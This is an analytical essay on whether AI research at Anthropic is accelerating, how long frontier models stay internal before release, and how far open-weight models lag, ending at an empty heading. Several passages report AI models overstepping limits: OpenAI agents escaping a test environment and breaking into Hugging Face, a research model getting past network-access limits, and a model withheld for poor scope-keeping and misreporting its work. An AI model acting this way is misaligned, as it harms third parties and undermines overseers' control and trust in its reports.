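Part of the argument is that the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, as 80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* points out. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started an acceleration, but METR doubted that either could have sustained it for a year. METR also thought that causes other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview. METR treated employees' reports of much larger gains from AI as very weak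 evidence.

METR found no bottleneck in computing power, data or research ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the project and had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Estimates with and without unreleased models

Three of the models that METR examined were unknown to the public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the one codenamed Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that this was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

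The move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small and well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models mattered more because they came after Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who saw only public models could argue for a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

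Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who went further and wrote that the acceleration is visible only when one counts internal models. Epoch's public scores suggest that this claim is too strong. Anthropic's best public score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Fable 5 in June 2026.

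That public estimate is sensitive to the choice of end date and to measurement error. An analyst who stopped at Opus 4.8, twelve days before Fable 5, would have got 1.3. One who waited until 13 August, when the table ends without a better Claude model, would have got 1.4. Measurement error in the two end points alone could put the figure at Fable 5 anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.1.

The choice of models and dates changes the answer more than the inclusion of secret ones does:

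| Scores used | Speed-up since about October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI with the newest unreleased models (METR) | 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI as Anthropic reported it with Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's estimate under alternative choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Public ECI scores, Claude models only, to June 2026 | 1.7 |
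| Public ECI scores, best model of any company, to June 2026 | 1.4, or 1.0 if the break is at GPT-5 |

For the last row, the top score rose by 12.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from there to Fable 5. If the period is split two months earlier, at the release of GPT-5, both rates are roughly 15 points a year, the figure already noted. The apparent speed-up is a weak warning because it disappears when the dividing date moves by two months. If Fable 5 had been the only evidence, an outsider in June 2026 could reasonably have suspected a speed-up at Anthropic but could not have shown one across the industry.

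METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their capability, in which case part of its speed-up is catching up rather than new progress. Or Anthropic's rivals may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own earlier models the fairer comparison. Public scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

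### The dispute over the factor of two

The philosopher Toby Ord offered another reading of the AECI scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, he argues, the scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. As 80,000 Hours reports, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were the largest part of the argument that Anthropic had let METR publish, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

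Shlegeris is right about the report, but to accept his reply, readers must trust evidence they can't see. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR states that it removed a majority of the most informative evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that there was also some disagreement within METR's team.

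Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and thought it hard to say how much AI had contributed. With the redactions, outsiders can partly check the 1.9 against public scores but have almost nothing to check the 80% against.

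According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli set out to cast doubt on the result with public data but ended up convinced. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, called his earlier view seriously wrong. Their changes of mind are some evidence because both had expected otherwise, but they don't add new measurements.

METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A speed-up is a ratio, so a low starting rate inflates it. If Anthropic's scores now rise 26 points a year, that is 1.9 times a historical rate of 13.6, but 1.5 times a rate of 17. The speed-ups in the table above have the same weakness.

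The tasks in AECI also have answers that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that it does. It reports that the length of real task OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark points as research output. It doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because METR made no claim about companies other than Anthropic, and Naam used little or no Anthropic data. Benchmarks can also understate progress. 80,000 Hours notes that mathematics scores have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

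The size of the speed-up mattered in practice because Anthropic had set itself a threshold of AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In the public version of an August 2026 document, the company said it had not reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

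METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in its stock-market listing filing that it had crossed the two-years-in-one threshold. It based that decision partly on what it expected from its next models.

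METR's report came about 13 months after the start of an acceleration that began in October 2025 (a lead time of about minus 13 months). Part of the delay was the time the project took, and part was the year of scores METR needed to see a new slope. Outsiders had Fable 5's score in June 2026, about eight months after the change, but they could not yet tell whether it reflected a lasting acceleration or one large step.

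## Models in use before their release

METR could examine Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. Other analysts have to wait for a model's release, and the longer they wait, the later they are warned of a change in capability. They can calculate the delay afterwards in the few cases where someone disclosed when the developer finished the model or started using it.

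### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI still had to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, but an early version was ready to test. The company began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its own documentation, quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

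Buck and Anders estimate a gap of about ten months before the release of the reasoning model o1, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024. The starting date is uncertain because outsiders don't know how capable Q* was then. The case still matters because o1 began the one clear acceleration in the public scores. If Q* already had the new ability in November 2023, Epoch AI's study came nearly two and a half years after the change.

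By 2025 OpenAI was less secretive about its unreleased models. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) cites an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in the world's leading mathematics competition but was still months from release. Outsiders knew about the result but could not test the model on anything else.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

Anthropic has disclosed unusually exact dates for Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before staff could use a model widely, to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic put an early version into internal use on 24 February.

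Anthropic's official publications contained no hint of this. Its February risk report, which seems to have come out on the same day, covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. The first public sign was a leak on 26 March about a new tier of models larger and more capable than the Opus line.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and published its scores. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reports that more than 40 organisations received access to find flaws in their own code and in open-source software. A smaller outside group had already been using the model. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

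Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, was released to the public on 9 June. The release was soon suspended after the US government placed export controls on the model. In late June, *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, noted that Mythos had been in internal use for four months without a public release.

The progress that a delay hides is the pace of progress multiplied by the length of the delay. The table uses the usual rate of about 15 ECI points a year, and then twice that rate:

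| From first internal use on 24 February to | Days | Hidden at 15 points a year | Hidden at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, 26 March | 30 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Announcement and limited access, 7 April | 42 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 105 | 4.3 | 8.6 |

An outsider who waited for a model's public release missed about four points of improvement at the usual pace of progress, and about eight at twice that pace. Four points is the smallest gap that one score can show convincingly.

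These averages describe steady progress, but Mythos Preview was a jump. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* compares the scores Anthropic published in April with those of rival models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Mythos Preview scored 77.8, compared with 53.4 for Opus 4.6 and 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On problems from the US mathematics olympiad it scored 97.6, but GPT-5.4 already scored 95.2. On graduate-level science questions it led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.2 points. An analyst who relied on public models in early April would therefore have badly underestimated the best programming ability but been nearly right about mathematics and science.

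The lag of 42 days could be wrong in either direction. Staff received an early version in February, and the April scores belong to a later one, so that level of ability may have existed for less than 42 days. But the model already looked strong during training, before anyone used it for work. The 105 days end with the release of a different model, and Mythos Preview's own lag had no end date as of June. Statisticians call such a lag censored, meaning it is known only to be longer than the time observed so far. An analyst who averages the lags of released models leaves out these cases, which include the longest lags, and gets an average that is too short.

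### OpenAI's Astra models

On 7 August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out the model reaching "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The rollout began two days later with organisations in the Daybreak Access programme, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying customers were to follow "in the coming days".

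The August notice came 27 days before the rollout of Astra began, but OpenAI already had the model by then. The rollout did not bring wide access to the ability that had prompted the notice, because OpenAI limited Astra's strongest hacking capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI never released its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned an October release but announced in late September that it was holding the model back. OpenAI said this was because the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

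OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It had planned another release in between, four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra, but decided not to sell the model it had built. Someone who looked only at release dates might have concluded that OpenAI was developing models more slowly.

For part of the interval, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI did stop training and evaluating its most capable models, because an internal research model had got past the limits on its network access. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) takes these dates from a safety statement that OpenAI published on 18 November. The release dates can't show how much of the 75 days was due to the halt in training and how much to the decision about GPT-6.1.

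In July, the public learned that OpenAI had a stronger model than the ones it sold, but only because a test of hacking ability went wrong. OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and to "an even more capable pre-release model". The attack began on 11 July, so OpenAI was testing the stronger model within two days of Sol's release on 9 July.

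### A stronger model under the same name

The list of releases also omits improvements to a model that keeps its name. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a later checkpoint can be much more capable than an earlier one.

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview that completed the simulated attack "Cooling Tower" in AISI's tests also did better on an older exercise, "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It completed that attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5.

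An earlier checkpoint could have had a little of the ability and still failed all ten attempts, since a model with a 10% chance of completing an exercise would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. But the newer version did better across AISI's hacking tests as well as on Cooling Tower, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

A developer can also get better results from an unchanged checkpoint by letting it work longer. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on these exercises and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gained the most from larger token budgets. A developer with plenty of computing power may therefore see abilities in its own model that customers on an ordinary plan never see, even after release.

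Checkpoints also make it harder to date a published score. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, before the model's release later that month. A score from such a test may be for a version that no customer ever uses.

### What moves a release date

Safety testing delays some releases, usually by days or weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines* lists how long outside evaluators had access to models before launch. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also omits the many models for which nobody published a duration. METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release in August 2025, but had GPT-4.5 for only seven days. The UK's AISI had Opus 4.6 for three working days.

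The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. If Anthropic had given AISI that long and waited for the results, Opus 4.6 would have come out more than three weeks later with the same abilities. Testing of this length is enough to distort a series in which releases come a few weeks apart, though it can't account for seven or ten months.

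Governments delay releases too. Besides the export controls on Fable, *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions US restrictions on GPT-5.6 before its release in July. It also lists rules that take effect when a developer wants to release a model, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks before releasing a new frontier model. Such rules can postpone the release while leaving the developer's own staff free to use the model, so the lag grows and capability keeps rising. The export controls on Fable, however, may have delayed internal use as well.

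A company may also lack the computing capacity to serve a large model to everyone. R&D World argues that this probably contributed to the restrictions on Mythos Preview. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped Claude subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software. Its chat service had been down for about 27 hours over 90 days (98.73% availability). This evidence is circumstantial, and Anthropic attributed its decision largely to the model's hacking ability. If capacity did matter, a company could release a model simply because a new data centre had opened.

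Even the decision to withhold Mythos Preview for safety reasons was a matter of judgement. Anthropic states in a footnote that its safety policy did not require this, so other managers with the same model and policy could have sold it in April.

Disappointing results can also stop a release. The Algorithmic Bridge's *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* describes Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic trained in 2024 and never released. Bloomberg reported at the time that the model beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost justified.

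Competition usually pushes companies to release models sooner. Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. Companies may also time individual releases for commercial reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, although nobody has shown that OpenAI chose the date for that reason.

### Signs that appear before a release

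The leak about Mythos came 12 days before the announcement and 75 days before the public release of Fable 5. It included claims about size and ability, but no scores that an analyst could have charted.

Model names are weaker evidence still. People find them in product code, on company web pages and in news reports, but a name shows only that the company planned a product at some point. In October 2024 the name Claude 3.5 Opus disappeared from Anthropic's list of models, and some readers concluded that the company had scrapped it. On 11 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company still planned to release it. Two days later Bloomberg reported disappointing results for the model, but in December the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it had performed well. Analysts who had noticed the missing name immediately still didn't know two months later how good the model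 was.

The Algorithmic Bridge then built a larger theory on this case, that OpenAI already had GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use. The author called it pure speculation. OpenAI's release of a model called GPT-5 in August 2025 doesn't confirm the theory, because a successor to GPT-4 was likely to appear eventually either way.

System cards, the technical documents that developers publish about their models, contain far better information but seldom come early. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day of the rollout, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated the day of that model's release. The card for Mythos Preview was an exception, appearing 63 days before the public could use a model of that class. For measuring lags, its most useful detail is the date of first internal use. If every card gave this date, analysts could at least correct their series afterwards.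 Both OpenAI cards have a section on internal deployment, where the date would belong.

Reports by outside reviewers come even later. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026 on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. That was seven weeks after the period ended and six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Notices that a model may cross a danger threshold have the best combination of timing and content. OpenAI's notice about Astra named a specific ability, came from people who had tested the model, and appeared almost four weeks before the rollout. It was also correct, but that is only one case. A company can easily say it "cannot rule out" that a model crosses a threshold. If OpenAI said this about every new model, outsiders would learn nothing from the notice about any particular one. "Critical" is also the top level, so OpenAI has no higher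 level to announce if hacking ability jumps again.

OpenAI's system card describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first externally released model to reach the company's "high" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The phrase "externally released" leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

Some models become known before their release through results produced with them. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. Other mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so this is firmer evidence than a rumour. But companies publish successes and not failures, and a proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds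 or what it can do outside mathematics.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a regular measurement. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's internal figures on how well its models predict text, and proposed that all developers use the same measure. Perplexity is

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better.

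Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a chart from OpenAI that includes an unreleased model. He reports that it shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The chart gives outsiders an official sign of progress beyond the best public model. If OpenAI releases the internal model, they can also see how long before the release the chart appeared.

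Perplexity reflects only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the chart, although almost three years separate them. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning. Even if OpenAI had published the chart all along, the chart would have given no warning of o1, the case in which a new ability stayed private longest. Comparisons between companies are difficult because their models split text into pieces differently and learn from different data. OpenAI also acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

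### Whether the gap will stay short

Buck, the Redwood post's main author, guesses that a job at a leading AI company would be worth as much to him as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Company employees he asked gave similar answers. The estimate covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how companies train and supervise their models, so it isn't a measured release lag. Buck also talks to company researchers all the time, so an analyst who reads only public documents is further behind.

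Buck and Anders think employees learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than outsiders, because competition pushes companies to sell a model soon after testing it. They treat Mythos as a mild exception because Anthropic withheld the model but published its results about a month after internal use began (six weeks, going by the dates).

Delaney and Acharya expect the gap to widen. They argue that once a model can do a good part of a researcher's job, a company gains more by keeping it to itself than by selling it to rivals. Buck and Anders accept that this could happen if one company pulled ahead and felt secure in its lead, perhaps because its own AI was speeding up its research. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon any company will have such a lead.

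Graham's forecast in April shows how hard it is to judge a company's lead, even from inside the company. He expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. SecureBio was testing GPT-5.5 that week, and OpenAI released it before the end of the month. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview in AISI's hacking tests, though it did worse on The Last Ones.

Safety concerns could widen the gap even without a clear leader. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding back public releases unless the company also slows development and internal use. It warns that an AI with hidden flaws could shape its successors inside the company while the public and most of the government knew only older models. The main argument for delay is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Delaney and Acharya make this argument and suggest that security firms use the interval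 to find and repair security flaws before attackers get similar models. *Beware delaying public deployment* grants that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run.

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether AI companies will keep releasing their best models. OpenAI was selling a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra within two months of shelving Astra, which suggests that commercial pressure still leads companies to release models. But employees at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills that colleagues were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Neither company had decided to, according to unwire.hk. If the companies did, customers would get products built for particular uses, and the best general model might never be released.

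A lag that changes distorts the trend in public scores as well as delaying it. If the lag stays the same, public scores follow internal ones at a fixed distance and rise at the same pace. Otherwise

public pace = internal pace × (1 − growth of the lag)

with the growth in months of lag per month. Suppose the lag really shrank from ten months for o1 in September 2024 to three and a half for Fable 5 in June 2026. That is a fall of 6.5 months in 21, or 0.31 a month, and public scores would have risen 31% faster than internal capability did. Two cases from different companies are too few to show that this happened.

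A growing lag would do more harm to a warning system. If the lag lengthened by six months over the next year, public releases in that year would reflect only six months of internal progress. Outsiders would therefore see no acceleration if internal progress doubled from 15 points a year to 30, roughly the change that METR estimated for Anthropic, because public scores would still rise by 15 points a year.

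## From closed release to open-weight release

A closed model's release comes too late to warn that an ability exists, but it gives early warning that anyone will be able to download an equally good model. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones by some months, so an analyst can count forward from each closed release to estimate when an open-weight model will match it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the lag as preparation time. During that time, defenders with access to the best closed models can act before other people get the same abilities without the safeguards.

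### Measuring the lag

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures the lag in four steps:

1. Choose a series of threshold scores on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model to reach it and note its release date.
3. Do the same for the first open-weight model.
4. Subtract the earlier date from the later one, and average the results.

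OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, passed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, passed some of them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months.

The subtraction is impossible when no open-weight model has reached the threshold yet. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it is now month 12:

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
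|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Month 0 | Month 4 | 4 |
| 50% | Month 2 | Month 7 | 5 |
| 60% | Month 4 | Month 10 | 6 |
| 70% | Month 5 | None yet | At least 7 |
| 80% | Month 10 | None yet | At least 2 |

The three finished lags average 5 months. The lag at 70% has already lasted 7 months, so the average of all four would be 5.5 months even if an open-weight model reached that score today. Unfinished lags are censored, like the release lag of Mythos Preview, and leaving them out biases this average downwards too.

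Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they solve it by counting each case for as long as they have observed it. With this method, we estimate from the table that a quarter of thresholds remain unmatched after six months. If we used only the finished lags, the estimate would be zero.

*How far behind are open models?* avoids the problem by assigning each lag to the date of the open-weight release, so it measures how old the gaps are that open-weight models are closing now. That allows a fair comparison with earlier years. But the finished lags may underestimate how long a new gap will last after a strong closed model is released.

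Epoch AI now calculates the lag for each day. It takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, so the daily average is longer than the lag on release days. If a better open-weight model comes out every 60 days and is 90 days behind at release, the lag rises from 90 to 150 days before it drops again, and averages 120.

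### Why estimates run from three months to ten

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At times there was no gap, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini. For January to May 2026, the average gap was four months. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over scores to averaging over days.

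Both estimates are lenient about what counts as catching up. In the 2026 version, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled data, and an open-weight model had to beat the closed one in only 5% of these trials. If its estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. The size of the gap supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year

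8 / 14 × 12 months = 6.9 months

An analyst estimating how long after a closed release an equal open-weight model will appear should therefore start from six months or more, and use four months for a model that may be nearly as good.

Estimates of the open-weight lag in hacking vary with the kind of test. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. On simulated multi-step attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated attacks than short tasks. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

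Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses Epoch's cyber version of the ECI to place Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI, that index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure one type of hacking skill. AISI's estimate of a four-month lag on short tasks doesn't exceed Epoch's estimate of the general lag, so open-weight models aren't necessarily further behind on hacking than on everything else.

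*How far behind are open models?* finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers of open-weight models train more heavily for them or fail to remove the questions from their training data. The paper suggests that the lag on real work may be longer still.

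But part of the difference could be an artefact of testing. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and these services sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI has also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and this may have raised the closed models' scores.

Even the lag behind a single closed model depends on the choice of tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), used a set of benchmarks typical of the period and found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. On these benchmarks, DeepSeek caught up only with an updated R1 in May 2025, although the original R1 had passed some thresholds after 4.3 months.

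A developer can choose a test on which the lag disappears. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored higher than two leading closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known software flaws. Two months later, Barry put GLM-5.3 half a year behind.

### Counting from April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI puts the lag between closed and open-weight models at four to seven months, which would place the release of an open-weight model of equal capability between 7 August and 7 November.

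When Axios reported on GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only selected security partners had access. Z.ai had held back the weights for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An analyst who used the announcement date would therefore have dated wide access too early. The weights were out by 29 September, when Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models similar in capability to Mythos Preview had arrived. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could turn software flaws into working attacks without human help.

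If GLM-5.3 counts as an equal, the countdown ended between 129 and 175 days (4.2 to 5.7 months) after Anthropic's announcement, which is inside the window. But it is unclear whether the model should count. Counting back six to seven months from Barry's estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the announcement, while counting back from when Z.ai presented the model gives January or February, when no closed model on sale could do what Mythos Preview did. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, so its judgement is not neutral.

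The test is also easier than it looks, because AISI published the range of four to seven months only in July. The lag of six to ten months AISI measured in 2025 would have put the window between October 2026 and February 2027, after GLM-5.3 was already available. Epoch's lag of 3.5 months, public in April, would have put the date in late July.

General ability seems to have spread faster. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out. Moonshot had announced the weights for the end of July. If it kept to that date, Kimi K3 matched the level closed models had reached in late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

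### The line that reached zero on 3 December

Some forecasters expected the lag between closed releases and comparable open-weight releases to shrink and then disappear. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026) plotted this lag using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026.

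Dborin himself doubted the result and repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks. The average lag across them was flat, at just under five months. On coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to only one or two, while on most other tests the lag had grown moderately. The trend on the main index therefore reflected rapid catching up in coding, which could not continue for long with only a month or two left to close.

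On 3 December Raschka measured the lag using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a scale meant for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days before. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The gap was also wide on the different index that Dborin used. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from Tom's Hardware, gives November scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

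Forecasts of when the lag will reach zero are very sensitive to the last few points. Suppose the lag fell from 12 months to 4 over two years. A line through those two values reaches zero 12 months later. If the last value should have been 5 months, the line reaches zero after about 17 months, so an error of one month in the lag moves the forecast by about five. Measured lags differ by several months depending on the test, which makes the forecast date almost meaningless.

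Actual lags haven't fallen in a straight line. Raschka puts the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 six months later, and 95 and 64 for the two Kimi models in 2026. Cloutier and colleagues instead describe a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out how it was done and catch up. A line fitted while the gap is closing will project a lag of zero even if the next jump is about to reopen the gap. Copying also gets harder to sustain as the lag shrinks, since a developer that has caught up no longer has a more advanced model to copy.

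Cloutier and colleagues boldly extrapolate that the time needed to catch up halves with every cycle. They have data from only three cycles, and the last one fits poorly. Open-weight models took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, a little over half of the 8.5 months they took to pass o1-preview, but they took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

### When the countdown really starts

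AISI and Epoch measure lags from the release dates of closed models, so a strict forecast for models of the Mythos class would start with Fable 5 in June, and not with the April announcement. The choice makes a large difference:

| Start of the countdown | Days until 29 September, when GLM-5.3's weights were out | Forecast window, adding four to seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February | 217 | 24 June to 24 September |
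| Announcement, 7 April | 175 | 7 August to 7 November |
| Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 112 | 9 October to 9 January |

Someone who started counting in June would have expected at least four months' notice and got less. The reason is that other developers can make progress while a closed model is still private:

notice after public release = time others need once the ability exists − time it stays private

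Suppose open-weight developers need eight months to match a closed model after it is built, and closed developers usually release a model two months after building it. The measured lag between the closed and open-weight releases is then six months. If a company instead keeps a model private for five months, the public gets only three months' notice, but an analyst who relies on the old lag still expects six. Real private periods have varied by more than the three months in this example, from three and a half months for Fable 5 to perhaps ten for o1.

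The argument is weaker if developers of open-weight models depend on copying. They can't distil a stronger model until they have access to its outputs, so keeping that model private delays them too. GLM-5.3 doesn't show how much copying matters. Z.ai presented it 66 days after Fable 5 came out, which left little time for copying. But Z.ai made it by further training GLM-5.2, which can be quick, so there may have been enough time.

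### What could break the pattern

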